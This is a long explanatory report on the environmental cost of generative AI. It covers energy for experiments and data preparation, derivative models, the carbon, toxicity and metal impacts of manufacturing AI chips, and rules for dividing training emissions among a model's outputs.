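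The share was much lower for Noor, a set of Arabic language models with up to 13 billion parameters. In *A Holistic Assessment of the Carbon Footprint of Noor*, Lakim, Almazrouei and colleagues (2022) estimated most of the project's figures from rated power and running times. The project used 59 MWh, including 41.6 MWh for the main training and 10.7 MWh for experiments. The rest went to data work and the researchers' own laptops.

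Lakim and colleagues also show that electricity use can be a poor guide to emissions within one project. The experiments ran in Luxembourg on electricity that emitted 60 grams of CO2e per kilowatt-hour, and they produced 0.65 tonnes. Storing and moving the data used a third as much electricity but produced 4.2 tonnes, because the researchers assigned that electricity to a data centre in Bahrain, at 1,188 grams per kilowatt-hour. Three return trips between Paris and Abu Dhabi by four scientists added 6.4 tonnes, 18% of the project's 36.5-tonne total.

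Companies publish nothing comparable, but some of their spending is known. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares what three companies spent on computing for research and development with the estimated cost of their final training runs. The final runs accounted for 9.6% of this spending at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, both Chinese companies. MiniMax's video model Hailuo 02 probably accounts for about 40% of the company's spending on final runs, but the estimate of that model's cost is very uncertain, ranging from $5 million to $51 million.

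These are shares of spending, and the final runs' share of electricity is probably somewhat higher. Chips are idle more often during experiments, and an idle rented chip costs the same as a busy one but draws less power. The budgets also include research for models that were never released.

Meta's *Sustainable AI* (Carole-Jean Wu and colleagues, 2022) divides the power capacity of the company's AI systems into 10% for experiments, 20% for training and 70% for inference. Excluding inference, experiments again make up a third. But the paper dealt largely with recommendation systems, and shares of capacity may differ from shares of electricity used.

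The range is too wide for a single multiplier to convert the energy used in a final run into the energy used in a whole project. The fuller estimate for Llama 4 Scout's final run was 6,200 MWh. Adding experiments in the same proportion as Noor gives a total of 7,800 MWh, and using Olmo 3's proportion gives about 33,000 MWh. Given the spending data, the higher figure is the better guess for a recent model from a large company, though Meta probably shared many of the experiments among all its Llama 4 models.

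### What it takes to assemble a training set

Data collection usually begins with a crawler, a program that follows links across the web and copies what it finds. Many developers instead download collections from Common Crawl, a non-profit that crawls the web and publishes the results. The Noor team downloaded 21 of these collections, about 210 terabytes. At the team's assumed 6.38 kWh per terabyte, the download used 1.3 MWh. That figure excludes the energy used by Common Crawl's own machines and by the websites that served the pages.

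For some websites this load is considerable. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported in *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects* (2025) that the bandwidth used to download its images and videos had grown by 50% since January 2024, largely because of programs gathering material for AI. Bots accounted for about 35% of page views but 65% of the most expensive traffic, because they also request obscure pages that the foundation has to fetch from its central data centres. These figures don't measure electricity use or show which models the traffic was for.

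When a developer licenses training data instead of crawling the web for it, the rights holder still has to deliver the files and the developer still has to store them, so licensing saves little electricity.

Storing text takes little energy. Lakim and colleagues assume 11.3 watts per terabyte, or 99 kWh a year, including cooling and a backup copy. The 25 terabytes they kept after processing used 1.3 MWh in six months. A million hours of video at 3 gigabytes an hour would fill 3,000 terabytes and use almost 300 MWh a year at the same rate, five times as much as the entire Noor project. The rate comes from a 2019 study, and newer disks hold more data for the same power, so the figure today is probably lower.

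Filtering removes duplicates, sorts text by language and discards pages that a small language model rates as poor. Filtering the data for Noor occupied 16 servers for 381 hours and used an estimated 2.35 MWh, about 6% of the electricity used for the main training. The software sorted text in dozens of languages, so later projects could reuse the filtered text.

The energy needed to describe pictures, recordings and clips with another model depends heavily on how the developer runs that model. In Morrison and colleagues' tests with OLMo 2 13B, a text model, one chip used 0.033 kWh to answer 2,400 prompts that arrived all at once, and 0.386 kWh when they arrived at one per second. At those rates, a billion descriptions of similar length (about 200 tokens) would take 14 MWh or 161 MWh. The lower figure is more relevant because a developer can process a whole collection in large batches, although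 a model that also processes pictures or video would need more energy. Transcribing speech or song lyrics works in the same way, and its energy use grows with the hours of sound.

Most image, music and video models also need an encoder to compress the files before training. Running the encoder once and saving the output requires one pass through the collection and disk space. If the encoder runs at every training step instead, a separate figure for data preparation does not include its electricity use.

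Some training data is itself generated by models. For Olmo 3, the developers used about 4.9 million GPU-hours on Frontier, a US government supercomputer, to generate example answers and remove problems that the model already found too easy. Morrison and colleagues estimate the emissions at 675 tonnes, slightly more than the 647 tonnes from all the final training runs. The estimate is rough because it assumes 200 watts per processor and uses the carbon intensity and overheads of the project's data centre in Texas, although Frontier is in Tennessee. Even so, preparing data for the later stages evidently used about as much electricity as the final training.

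People do the remaining work, such as checking descriptions, labelling recordings and choosing the better of two outputs. Lakim and colleagues assume 100 watts for a researcher's laptop and screen. At that rate, a thousand annotators working full time for six months would use 100 MWh, excluding their offices and travel.

None of these project accounts, which all concern language models, gives a measurement of the energy or materials used for crawling itself, describing or transcribing material, encoding sound and video, or human annotation. These steps use the most resources in music and video models, where each item is larger and often comes without a usable description.

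### Who supplied the music

Estimating the cost of a training set requires knowing where it came from, which is often unclear for music. In *Data Collection in Music Generation Training Sets*, Morreale, Sharma and Wei (2023) reviewed papers from 2013 to 2022 at ISMIR, the main conference on computer analysis of music, and found 115 datasets that researchers had used, or could use, to train music generators. The creators of 49 of them (42.6%) had gathered whatever music they found online without asking permission. For another 18, there was no record of how the music was collected.

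Musicians took part in the creation of only 17 datasets, and only five involved payment, either to musicians or to an online store. For three datasets, the creators reported asking musicians for permission to train on their work, and in one case it is unclear whether the musicians knew that this included generating music. One dataset consisted of recordings from students' entrance exams, made without the students' consent. Even the most popular dataset, POP909, came with no explanation of where its 909 songs were from.

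These figures describe academic research, and commercial developers may do better or worse. They also don't show whether the copying was lawful, since some of the most common collections contain Bach chorales and other old music. Missing source records make energy use harder to estimate, because no one can tell how much material the creators downloaded and threw away, or whether they paid for new studio recordings.

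Reusing datasets makes energy and material use even harder to attribute to a particular model. Of the 82 papers that introduced a new music model, 62 relied at least partly on existing datasets, so the electricity used to collect one dataset may have to be divided among a dozen models.

### Fine-tunes and other derivatives

A released model can also be the starting point for other models. Fine-tuning continues its training on a smaller, specialised set of examples, such as one illustrator's drawings. Adapter training takes less computation because it leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small number of additional ones. Quantisation stores the parameters with less precision so that the model can run on smaller machines. Merging combines the parameters of several models, and distillation trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one.

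The energy needed to make later versions of a model can vary widely. Olmo 3's developers turned the same 32-billion-parameter base model into one version that follows instructions and another that reasons at length before answering. Training the first took an additional 5.7 MWh, while the second took 98 MWh, 17 times as much. During reinforcement learning, the reasoning model generated attempts averaging more than 10,000 tokens, which accounted for 87% of the additional energy. The chips that updated the model were idle about three quarters of the time, waiting for new attempts.

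Both versions took far less energy to train than the base model, which used 1,515 MWh. Training about 15 reasoning versions, or 268 of the simpler kind, would use the same amount. But this comparison covers only the final training runs. Including failed attempts and tests, reinforcement learning for the whole series took 1.41 million GPU-hours, slightly more than the final training of both base models.

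How much computing derivatives use in total therefore depends on how many there are and how many experiments each one needs. Raza and colleagues argue that together they can take more computing than training the original model. For Llama 3, they cite 146 documented derivatives, each taking between 1 and 500 GPU-hours, and put the total at 0.5 to 3 times the 7.7 million GPU-hours used to train the base models. Their inputs don't support this, because even at 500 GPU-hours each, the 146 derivatives would total 73,000 GPU-hours, less than 1% of the original training. Reaching half would take 7,700 derivatives at 500 GPU-hours each. That many may exist, since the model-sharing site Hugging Face hosts more than two million models, datasets and applications, but nobody knows how much computing most of them took.

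This lack of information is the better argument for Data and Impact Accounting, the proposal by Raza and colleagues. Anyone who publishes an open model would state on its page the hardware, the GPU-hours, the water use, the carbon intensity or location of the electricity, the method behind the estimate, and the models it was derived from. Software would fill in most of this, and a public dashboard would add up the reported emissions along each lineage. If each entry covers only the additional computing, the total counts the base model once, however many models are derived from it.

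The scheme is voluntary, and Raza and colleagues want the major open releases to follow it by 2027. They expect it to reduce redundant computing by 15 to 50%, because people could look up an existing fine-tune instead of making another, but these percentages are assumptions. They concede that developers may report too little, but argue that rough numbers are enough to find the largest sources. That seems right for GPU-hours, which are easy to check against a model's size, but less convincing for abandoned experiments, which don't appear on a model's public page.

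A model can also be developed from another company's model. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude models to train its own. The electricity used to generate those exchanges would appear in Anthropic's accounts as ordinary customer use and would not appear in MiniMax's.

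## Making the chips and the buildings

All the estimates so far begin with a finished chip in a working data centre. *Environmental Impact of Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a review of studies, describes the manufacture of that hardware as largely invisible in accounts of operational carbon. On an ordinary electricity grid, manufacturing adds little to a training run's greenhouse gas emissions but causes most of the cancer-related toxicity and metal depletion.

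### From the mine to the scrapyard

Manufacturers refine quartz into very pure silicon, grow it into a crystal and slice the crystal into wafers. A fabrication plant then builds circuits on each wafer in hundreds of steps, laying down thin films, printing patterns on them with light and etching away the unwanted material. Electricity causes about half the reported emissions of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, as Schneider, Xu and colleagues note in *Life-Cycle Emissions of AI Hardware* (2025).

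Etching and cleaning also use fluorinated gases, some of which warm the climate thousands of times as much as the same mass of carbon dioxide. A plant's emissions therefore depend on how much of the gas it destroys before it escapes. Between steps, the plant rinses the wafers with ultrapure water, which contains almost no minerals or particles. Finer circuits take more steps and more energy per square centimetre. Some chips on every wafer fail, and an assessment has to add their impact to that of the working ones.

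Memory usually comes from a different plant, often in another country. High-bandwidth memory is a stack of memory chips with vertical connections running through it. It sits beside the processor on a shared piece of silicon, so data travels only millimetres. In Nvidia's carbon footprint for a board with eight H100s, this memory accounts for the largest share of emissions, at 42%. Other integrated circuits, including the processors, account for 25%, cooling parts for 18% and final assembly for 8.6%.

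Assemblers mount the processor and memory on a circuit board with gold contacts, voltage regulators and a heatsink, then combine several of these cards with a host computer. One of Google's TPU v5e machines has eight AI chips on two trays and a host on a third. According to Schneider and colleagues, manufacturing emits 747 kg of CO2e for each chip tray and 782 kg for the host, so about a third of manufacturing emissions come from the host's fairly ordinary computer parts. Transport, much of it by air, adds 471 kg per machine. Nvidia's footprint excludes emissions after the factory gate, so transport makes up only 0.4% of it.

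At the end of a chip's life, recyclers can recover copper, aluminium and steel, and some gold, silver and palladium. Schneider and colleagues estimate that this could offset up to 4% of the emissions from making the hardware, though they don't subtract the offset from their figures. The databases behind these assessments cover only legal disposal. They omit informal recycling, in which people may burn or dissolve circuit boards without protection, so the end-of-life figures are probably too low.

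### What one chip costs to make

The most detailed public assessment covers Nvidia's A100, the most widely used training chip from 2020 until late 2023. In *More than Carbon*, Falk, Ekchajzer and colleagues (2025) took apart broken cards donated by cloud companies. They dissolved the packaging of some components in hot sulphuric acid to measure the silicon inside, and ground up other parts to identify the elements in them. They used these measurements to correct the metal quantities in commercial databases of industrial processes, then calculated 16 kinds of environmental impact.

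Making one card emits about 128 kg of CO2e, or 141 kg with delivery and disposal. The processor and its memory cause 82% of the manufacturing emissions, and the heatsink causes less than 4%. But the heatsink causes 91% of the cancer-related toxicity of making the card and 80% of the metal depletion. It is 98% copper, and copper mining and refining release toxic by-products.

Falk and colleagues then applied the results to two training runs. For GPT-4 they assumed 57 million GPU-hours in Iowa, a number from unofficial sources. Manufacturing caused 94.5% of the run's cancer-related toxicity but less than 3% of its climate impact. For BLOOM, an open language model trained in France, manufacturing caused 99.6% of the toxicity. Manufacturing's share of the climate impact was also higher, about 13%, because French electricity is mostly nuclear.

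Both calculations cover only the cards and the electricity they draw, not the servers, network or cooling. They assume that every card draws its full 400 watts around the clock. The results also depend on the database used. When Falk and colleagues used a different one for the processor and memory, the estimated climate impact of those parts changed by around 50%.

Nvidia's own footprint for the eight-chip H100 board is 1,312 kg, or 164 kg per card. The company used data from its suppliers, which outsiders can't get, but it published too little about its assumptions for anyone to reproduce the result. Morand, Névéol and Ligozat (2026), in *The Rising Unsustainability of AI Graphics Cards Production*, estimate the footprint from published specifications instead:

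emissions per card = processor area × emissions per cm² + memory × emissions per gigabyte + a fixed amount for everything else

The formula gives 225 kg for the H100. Memory accounts for 176 kg of that, compared with 68 kg in Nvidia's footprint. At the formula's rate per gigabyte, 176 kg corresponds to 96 gigabytes, but the H100s on Nvidia's board have 80. With 80 gigabytes, the formula gives about 197 kg, which is 20% above Nvidia's total rather than 37%.

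For the A100, the formula gives 123 kg, very close to the teardown result. But the two estimates divide the emissions differently between memory and processor. The formula attributes about 74 kg to memory and 16 kg to the processor, whereas Morand and colleagues summarise the teardown as roughly 90% processor and 10% memory. The disagreement matters for newer cards because memory has grown fastest, by around 30% a year.

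Morand and colleagues applied the formula to 174 Nvidia cards and found that production emissions per card rose from around 50 kg in 2013 to around 200 kg for recent models. Estimated metal depletion stayed flat, almost entirely because the formula gives every card the same heatsink and circuit board. Using Epoch AI's sales estimates, they also calculated that producing the AI cards Nvidia sold in the year to September 2024 emitted about 700,000 tonnes of CO2e, with a range of 430,000 to 1.07 million. The 700,000 tonnes is less than half a percent of the 180 million tonnes that Carbon Trust attributes to the electricity used by all data centres in 2024.

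The estimate stops there because Nvidia hasn't published the processor area of its B200 and B300 chips, which began replacing the H100 in its sales at the end of 2024. The best assessments of Nvidia hardware therefore describe chips that large developers have mostly stopped buying.

In Google's assessment, Schneider and colleagues use a wider boundary that includes each chip's share of the host computer and the building as well as the chip itself. For wafer fabrication, they entered Google's own figures for chip size, failure rate and gas destruction into a simulated factory from Imec, a Belgian research centre. The results range from 386 kg per chip for the small TPU v4i to 1,101 kg for the TPU v5p, a training chip from 2023. Of that total, the AI chip and its delivery account for 585 kg, the host for 299 kg and the building for 218 kg. The 585 kg is still more than three times Nvidia's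 figure for an H100. Differences in memory, cooling parts, transport and databases probably explain some of the gap, but Google keeps too many specifications secret for outsiders to say how much.

Making Ironwood, a newer Google chip, produces more emissions than making the v5p. But Ironwood is so much faster that its manufacturing emissions per operation are 3.8 times lower, *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* reports (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026). This improvement took two years. If the computing used in the largest training runs grew 4.6 times a year over that period, the rate in Epoch AI's projection, it grew 21-fold, and the manufacturing emissions behind such a run would still have risen more than fivefold.

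Jouppi and colleagues recommend multiplying a model's operations by a chip's total emissions per operation for a quick estimate of the model's emissions. The units are easy to get wrong. In their own example, they calculate that training GPT-3 on the v5p would emit "83 million metric tons", but the correct result is 83 tonnes.

### Assigning hardware to a training run

The formula for a training run's share of the hardware is:

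embodied impact of the run = impact of making one chip × chip-hours used ÷ hours in the chip's useful life

Llama 4 Scout took 5.0 million GPU-hours. With Nvidia's 164 kg per H100 and a useful life of three years, or 26,280 hours, the calculation is:

164 kg × 5,000,000 ÷ 26,280 ≈ 31,200 kg, or 31 tonnes of CO2e

This assumes that the chips never stand idle. A chip that works half the time provides half as many useful hours, so each of those hours carries twice the impact. The table shows the result for Scout under different assumptions:

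| Useful life | Always in use | In use 85% of the time | In use 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 94 t | 110 t | 187 t |
| 3 years | 31 t | 37 t | 62 t |
| 6 years | 16 t | 18 t | 31 t |

The highest and lowest results differ by a factor of 12 for the same chips and the same run. Analysts also disagree about the useful life. Falk and colleagues use three years, based on failures in real computing clusters, while Google uses six. An earlier study of BLOOM assumed about the same emissions per A100 as Falk and colleagues, but a life of six years with 85% use, which gave 3 grams per GPU-hour instead of 5.4.

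Idle time increases the manufacturing impact of each useful hour more than it increases the electricity used. Falk and colleagues assume that an idle A100 draws 85 watts. If the card works half the time, the manufacturing impact per useful hour doubles, but the electricity per useful hour rises by only 21%. Cutting the cards' life from three years to one nearly triples the cancer-related toxicity of training GPT-4 but hardly changes the climate impact. Keeping chips busy and keeping them longer both reduce the manufacturing impact per useful hour, but the two can conflict because constant heavy use heats the silicon and may wear it out sooner.

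What an estimate includes matters as much as the chip lifetime it assumes. With Google's figure of 1,101 kg per v5p chip, spread over six years, a run of 5.0 million chip-hours would account for 105 tonnes. The same calculation for the H100 card alone gives 16 tonnes. The two chips aren't equivalent, but an estimate that counts only the cards is clearly too low for the whole installation.

Companies' annual emissions reports count all of the emissions from manufacturing hardware in the year it is bought, rather than spreading them over the hardware's life. A company that is expanding quickly therefore reports a higher share for hardware than a life cycle assessment would. Hardware suppliers account for about 32% of Google's corporate emissions in 2023, while manufacturing accounts for only about 25% of the lifetime emissions of its AI machines. Schneider and colleagues give this difference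 in accounting as the main reason for the gap.

### Why cleaner electricity raises the hardware's share

Carbon Trust compared published figures for four language models and found that embodied emissions made up between 11% and 34% of the life cycle total. The models were Google's T5 and Switch, BLOOM, and Mistral's Large 2, which Mistral assessed itself. The underlying studies cover different equipment and grids, so the range is little help in judging which model had the most wasteful hardware. It suggests, though, that a total that leaves out the hardware is noticeably too low.

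Much of the variation in such shares comes from the electricity. Making a TPU v6e, with its share of the host and the building, emits 692 kg of CO2e. The emissions from running it for six years depend on the supply and on the accounting method, as figures from Schneider and colleagues show:

| How the electricity is counted | Running | Making | Share from making |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location-based method | 5,759 kg | 692 kg | 11% |
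| Clean power credited only for the hours and places of use | 3,305 kg | 692 kg | 17% |
| Market-based method | 2,141 kg | 692 kg | 24% |
| Hypothetical supply with 90% clean power in every hour | 509 kg | 692 kg | 58% |

The first three rows describe the same chip on the same electricity and differ only in accounting. In the last row, emissions from running the chip actually fall, while those from manufacturing it stay the same. Location has the same effect on Scout. Using the fuller estimate of its electricity, the 31 tonnes for the cards are 20% of the total on Quebec's grid and less than 1% on Iowa's.

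The 24% in the third row is also based on two different accounting methods. The running emissions are market-based, but Google calculates the manufacturing emissions from the average electricity mix of the countries where the factories are. A chip buyer has little control over those grids. Schneider and colleagues estimate that if the factories also ran on 90% clean power, manufacturing emissions would fall by about 47%. Process gases and materials would account for much of what remained.

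Carbon Trust assumed that constructing a data centre, including its cooling and electrical equipment and their replacements, emits 7,000 kg of CO2e per square metre, or 117 kg a year over 60 years. It then compared this with the annual emissions from running the computers on the same square metre. The building adds 0.14% to those emissions for a densely packed site on average world electricity, 0.51% for a site in Virginia, and 8% for a lightly loaded site in France. Carbon Trust treats anything above 1% as significant, so it lets an assessment leave out the building only if a calculation justifies it.

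Google's figure for buildings is higher, at about 1.9% of the emissions from running its chips on average grid electricity, because Google spreads construction emissions over 20 years. Over 60 years, the figure would be about 0.6%, close to Carbon Trust's result for Virginia. Sixty years may be optimistic for a building designed around today's AI servers, but even if the structure lasts only 12 years, Carbon Trust's figure for Virginia rises only to 0.75%.

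### What a carbon figure leaves out

A carbon footprint is a life cycle assessment that covers a single kind of impact, as Kim, Yoo and Chung explain in *Toward Sustainable Generative AI* (2025). It is quicker to calculate and easier to compare than a full assessment, but it can't replace measuring the other impacts, because they come from different parts of the hardware. Halving the emissions from making the A100's processor would cut the card's carbon footprint by a third or more but leave its toxicity almost unchanged, because the toxicity comes mostly from the copper.

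To calculate metal depletion, analysts weight each metal by its scarcity relative to antimony and add up the results, so a gram of gold counts for far more than a gram of iron. Falk and colleagues found that using their laboratory measurements changed the A100's estimated carbon footprint by less than 2% but raised its estimated metal and mineral depletion by about 33%. Assessments that rely on generic databases may therefore be accurate enough for carbon but far off for metals. The A100 study also leaves out power supplies, cables and transformers. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026), an assessment of the speech model Moshi, attributes most embodied impact to graphics cards and memory but finds that power supplies also matter for metal depletion.

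The 94.5% for toxicity is a share, so it doesn't measure the size of the harm. Falk and colleagues compared each impact with an estimated safe limit for the planet, split equally among everyone alive. By that measure, training GPT-4 used up the yearly climate allowance of 11,522 people and the yearly cancer-toxicity allowance of 708. The climate impact is much larger relative to its limit, even though almost none of it comes from manufacturing. The toxicity figure is also less certain. It is a modelled estimate of extra cancer cases from the substances released, and it doesn't show whether a few people face a high risk or millions face a tiny one.

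Toxic pollution mostly harms people nearby, whereas greenhouse gases have the same effect on the climate wherever they are emitted. Copper mining digs up large areas of land and sometimes naturally radioactive ore, and it can send acidic water into rivers. Chip factories are concentrated in East and Southeast Asia. Falk and colleagues argue that people near the mines, factories and dumps bear much of this harm but have less access to the AI services the hardware supports. That seems plausible as a general pattern, but their assessment uses average conditions and doesn't trace the A100's copper to a particular mine or its pollution to a particular town.

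Water is partly an exception, because life cycle assessments do adjust it for local scarcity. In the study, running the cards caused about 86% of GPT-4's water impact. That impact includes water used to supply the electricity but not water used to cool the data centre. Manufacturing accounts for a smaller share, but it uses water in places such as Taiwan, where droughts recur and chip plants need water all year.

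Few assessments of AI models cover more than carbon. *Sustainability and Computing* describes one that includes metal use, for Stable Diffusion run as an image service. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025) also covers metals, but leaves out water and toxicity because there are no recent open data on them for computing equipment or data centres.

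## How a share of training is assigned to one output

A developer trains a model once, and people may then generate millions or billions of outputs with it. Bashir, Grimaldi and colleagues (2026), in *Amortizing AI Training Carbon Footprint*, start from a simple division:

training per output = total for training ÷ number of outputs over the model's lifetime

Suppose training an image model took 3,500 MWh, the lower GPU-hour estimate for Llama 4 Scout. Each image's share of that electricity is 350 watt-hours if people make 10 million images with the model, and 0.35 watt-hours if they make 10 billion. Carbon Trust uses a figure of about 2.9 watt-hours for generating an image. Training therefore accounts for 99% of the image's electricity in the first case and 11% in the second.

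Only the provider knows how many outputs a model has produced, and it has to forecast the total until it retires the model. Bashir and colleagues, who work for Amazon, list language models that stayed in service for 13 months (Claude 2) to 25 months (GPT-4). Models don't wear out, so their lifetimes depend mostly on when a better one appears. Nobody can count the outputs of open models, because anyone can download and run them privately.

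The total for training is uncertain too. BLOOM's total is 24.7 tonnes of CO2e if it covers only the power the chips drew while working on the final run, and 123.8 tonnes if it also covers idle servers, hardware manufacture and the rest of the project. Bashir and colleagues calculate that the training assigned to one request can differ more than a hundredfold between two defensible reports on the same model.

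### Rules for dividing the total

Dividing training equally among outputs is the easiest rule to apply, because most providers already count requests for billing. It favours people whose requests take more computing. Within a single language model, one request can take six times the computing of another, yet the rule assigns both the same share of training.

A per-token rule assigns more training emissions to long answers than to short ones. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (2026), a proposed framework for companies that buy AI services, suggests a default of 0.1 kg of CO2e per million tokens for training. That is 10,000 tonnes, roughly what Meta reported for Llama 3, divided by an assumed 100 trillion tokens over the model's lifetime. The framework's example company uses 17.6 billion tokens a year, so its share is 1.76 tonnes, out of a total of 3.2 to 5.4 tonnes. If the model processed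 ten times as many tokens over its lifetime, the share would be 0.18 tonnes. The rule also assigns too little to some short outputs, since a short step in a model's reasoning can take more computing than a much longer plain answer.

The third option is to divide training by the computing or energy that each output needs. Bashir and colleagues recommend seconds of chip time for services that produce several kinds of media, and Carbon Trust prefers energy for video. Carbon Trust's model of an eight-second clip gives 494 watt-hours at 720p and 2,391 at 1080p. The table shows what happens if a service generates a million clips of each kind with a model that took 1,000 MWh to train:

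| Electricity per clip | 720p | 1080p |
|---|---|---|
| Generating the clip | 494 Wh | 2,391 Wh |
| Training, divided equally among clips | 500 Wh | 500 Wh |
| Training, divided by energy used | 171 Wh | 829 Wh |

If every clip is assigned an equal share of the training energy, the high-resolution clip appears to take 2.9 times as much electricity in total as the low-resolution one. If shares are proportional to the energy used to generate each clip, it takes 4.8 times as much, the same ratio as for generation alone. Carbon Trust prefers proportional shares because equal shares shift some of the training energy from high-resolution clips to low-resolution ones, which weakens the user's reason to choose the lower resolution. This argument is more about incentives than accuracy, since the training took 1,000 MWh whichever resolution people chose. Proportional shares are harder to calculate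 because the provider has to forecast the mix of outputs as well as their number.

AFNOR, the French standards body, uses a year of service instead of a single output. The formula in AFNOR's *Référentiel général pour l'IA frugale* is:

impact of one year = a × x + b + c × y

Here a is the impact of one request, x is the number of requests in the year, b is the fixed impact, including training, c is the impact of one retraining, and y is the number of retrainings. The formula has no term for the model's lifetime, so the assessor has to decide whether b includes all of the training impact or only one year's share. Spreading it over the lifetime gives developers a lower yearly figure the longer they keep a model in service. If training used 3,500 MWh, a model that lasts 25 months is assigned 1,680 MWh a year, and one that lasts 13 months is assigned 3,230 MWh.

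One can also divide training by revenue, but Bashir and colleagues advise against this for public reporting. A model would then look cleaner per dollar just because its owner charged more.

### Early retirement and retraining

Suppose a provider expects 10 billion outputs from a model that took 3,500 MWh to train, and reports 0.35 watt-hours of training energy for each. A competitor releases a better model, and the provider withdraws its own after 2 billion outputs. The reported figures account for only 700 MWh, and the remaining 2,800 MWh is not assigned to any output.

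Bashir and colleagues propose that the provider recalculate the share from actual use when the model is retired, which gives 1.75 watt-hours per output, five times the original figure. The same correction works for tokens, energy and years. Because it comes so late, customers who have already published totals would have to revise them. A cautious forecast at the start avoids some of these revisions, and the provider can lower the share later if the model proves popular.

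Retraining gives the provider more choice in how to assign energy. Suppose the provider updates the model halfway through its expected 10 billion outputs, using another 350 MWh. Adding this to the 1,750 MWh not yet assigned gives 0.42 watt-hours for each remaining output. If the provider instead calls the update a new model, each of its outputs is assigned only 0.07 watt-hours, and the unassigned 1,750 MWh is attributed to the old version. No standard defines when an update becomes a new model, so a developer could make its current version appear to have needed almost no training energy by renaming it. AFNOR's formula does at least include a separate term for retraining.

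Distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's outputs, raises a similar problem. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* would assign the emissions from generating those outputs to the smaller model, but leave those from training the larger model with the larger model. Assessors treat recycled aluminium the same way, counting the energy for reprocessing but not for the original smelting. This encourages distillation, but it gives the smaller model a lower footprint than it would have if the larger one existed only to teach it.

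### What counts as one output

Each of these rules needs a functional unit, the defined output to which an assessor attaches an impact. ISO 14044, the international standard for life cycle assessment, allows a comparison between two products only if the unit represents the same function at the same quality. Transport assessors also have to choose a unit, and a full bus looks worse than a car per kilometre driven but much better per passenger carried.

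Tokens are a workable unit for language models but suit video poorly, even in models that treat patches of a clip like tokens, because the energy grows faster than the number of patches. The model also repeats the whole calculation at every denoising step, so going from 25 steps to 50 doubles the energy without changing the number of tokens.

A megapixel-frame is a million pixels in one frame, so the unit covers both resolution and length, but the energy per megapixel-frame is not constant. In Carbon Trust's figures for the eight-second clip at 24 frames per second, each megapixel-frame takes 2.8 watt-hours at 720p and 6.0 at 1080p. Applying the 720p rate to the 1080p clip would give 1,110 watt-hours, less than half the 2,391 that the model predicts. The rate also rises with length, because total energy grows with roughly the square of the number of frames.

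Carbon Trust proposes a unit with fixed settings: a five-second video at 720p, 30 frames per second and 50 denoising steps. Providers would also publish equivalent figures for 1080p and 2160p. The weak point is the number of steps, which many services don't show users.

A fixed clip is still the wrong unit for comparing generated work with filmed work, since nobody commissions a five-second clip at 50 steps. Carbon Trust suggests using a finished scene or advertisement of stated length and quality, and including the discarded clips. Coca-Cola's holiday advertisement involved 70,000 clips, and the figure for one clip would not show how many others were made.

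### How use compares with training

The Carbon Trust estimates that inference for T5 and Switch, two early Google language models, produces roughly 1.5 to 2.5 times the emissions of training, which makes training 29 to 40% of the combined total. Both models are small by current standards, and training them took 86 and 179 MWh. Meta allocates 20% of its AI power capacity to training and 70% to inference, so inference gets 3.5 times as much as training. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) cites an estimate that inference takes 80 to 90% of all AI computing, or four to nine times as much as everything else combined.

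The figures for Meta and for the whole industry combine popular models with others that hardly anyone uses, so they are no guide to a particular model. Bashir and colleagues show how strongly the ratio depends on popularity. They take a large language model with 45,000 MWh of training and calculate training's share of the emissions per request:

| Requests per day | 10 million | 100 million | 2.5 billion | 10 billion |
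|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting only the final run | 94% | 63% | 6% | 2% |
| Counting experiments too | 99% | 89% | 25% | 8% |

If only the final training run counts, the range for T5 and Switch falls between the results for 100 million and 2.5 billion requests a day. A ratio measured on one model therefore applies to another only if both are used a similar amount relative to their training.

The balance between training and inference energy also depends on the kind of output. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* defines a crossover point at which a model's total inference energy equals its training energy. If training took 3,500 MWh, a text model reaches this point after 14.6 billion prompts, at Google's figure of 0.24 watt-hours for a typical prompt. An image model reaches it after 1.2 billion images, and a video model after only 39 million clips at 90 watt-hours each. A video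 model with a fairly small audience can therefore use more energy for inference than for training.

The training share is hardest to estimate for open video models. For one that artists run on their own workstations, Carbon Trust had to guess both the training emissions and the number of users. Its estimates of the training share range from 0.001 to 1.28 kg of CO2e per kilowatt-hour of use, a factor of about a thousand. The average American grid emits 0.41 kg per kilowatt-hour, so training could add almost nothing to the footprint of running the model or quadruple it. Most of the range comes from the assumed amount of use, which varies a hundredfold, while the assumed training emissions vary tenfold.

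### Whether users should count training

According to the marginal view, a user should count only what changes because of that user, which excludes training because it has already happened. Wickham (2026), in *What's the environmental impact of my AI usage?*, takes this approach and estimates that about six months of work with AI coding tools, using around 6 billion tokens, emitted 410 kg of CO2, excluding training and chip manufacture. At the default of 0.1 kg per million tokens, training would add 600 kg and more than double the total. But about 98% of those tokens were input that the provider had already processed and stored, which takes little new computing, so a per-token rule probably assigns too much of the training to Wickham.

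The average view treats a trained model as a capital good, like a factory whose construction counts towards everything it makes. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* draws this comparison and notes that assessments include capital goods unless their impact is negligible. A more direct argument for this view is that developers train the next model because they expect people to pay for it, and current use is their best evidence of that. If every additional billion paid outputs leads a developer to train one more model, each output causes on average a billionth of that training, even though almost no single output changes the decision.

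How far the argument that today's users pay for the next model holds depends on how closely training follows demand. A developer that trains with investors' money, or to keep up with a competitor, might have trained the same model with fewer users. If the argument holds, today's users should be assigned a share of the next model's training instead of the last one's, which the average view normally uses. Based on Epoch AI's growth rates for computing and efficiency, the energy used by the largest training runs more than triples each year, so the usual figure could be too low.

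Bashir and colleagues say that past emissions from chip manufacture belong in a report of what a product took to make, but not in a decision about where to run the next job, because that decision can't change them. The same applies to emissions from training, so the average figure is the right one for describing a finished work, and the marginal figure for deciding whether to generate another version.

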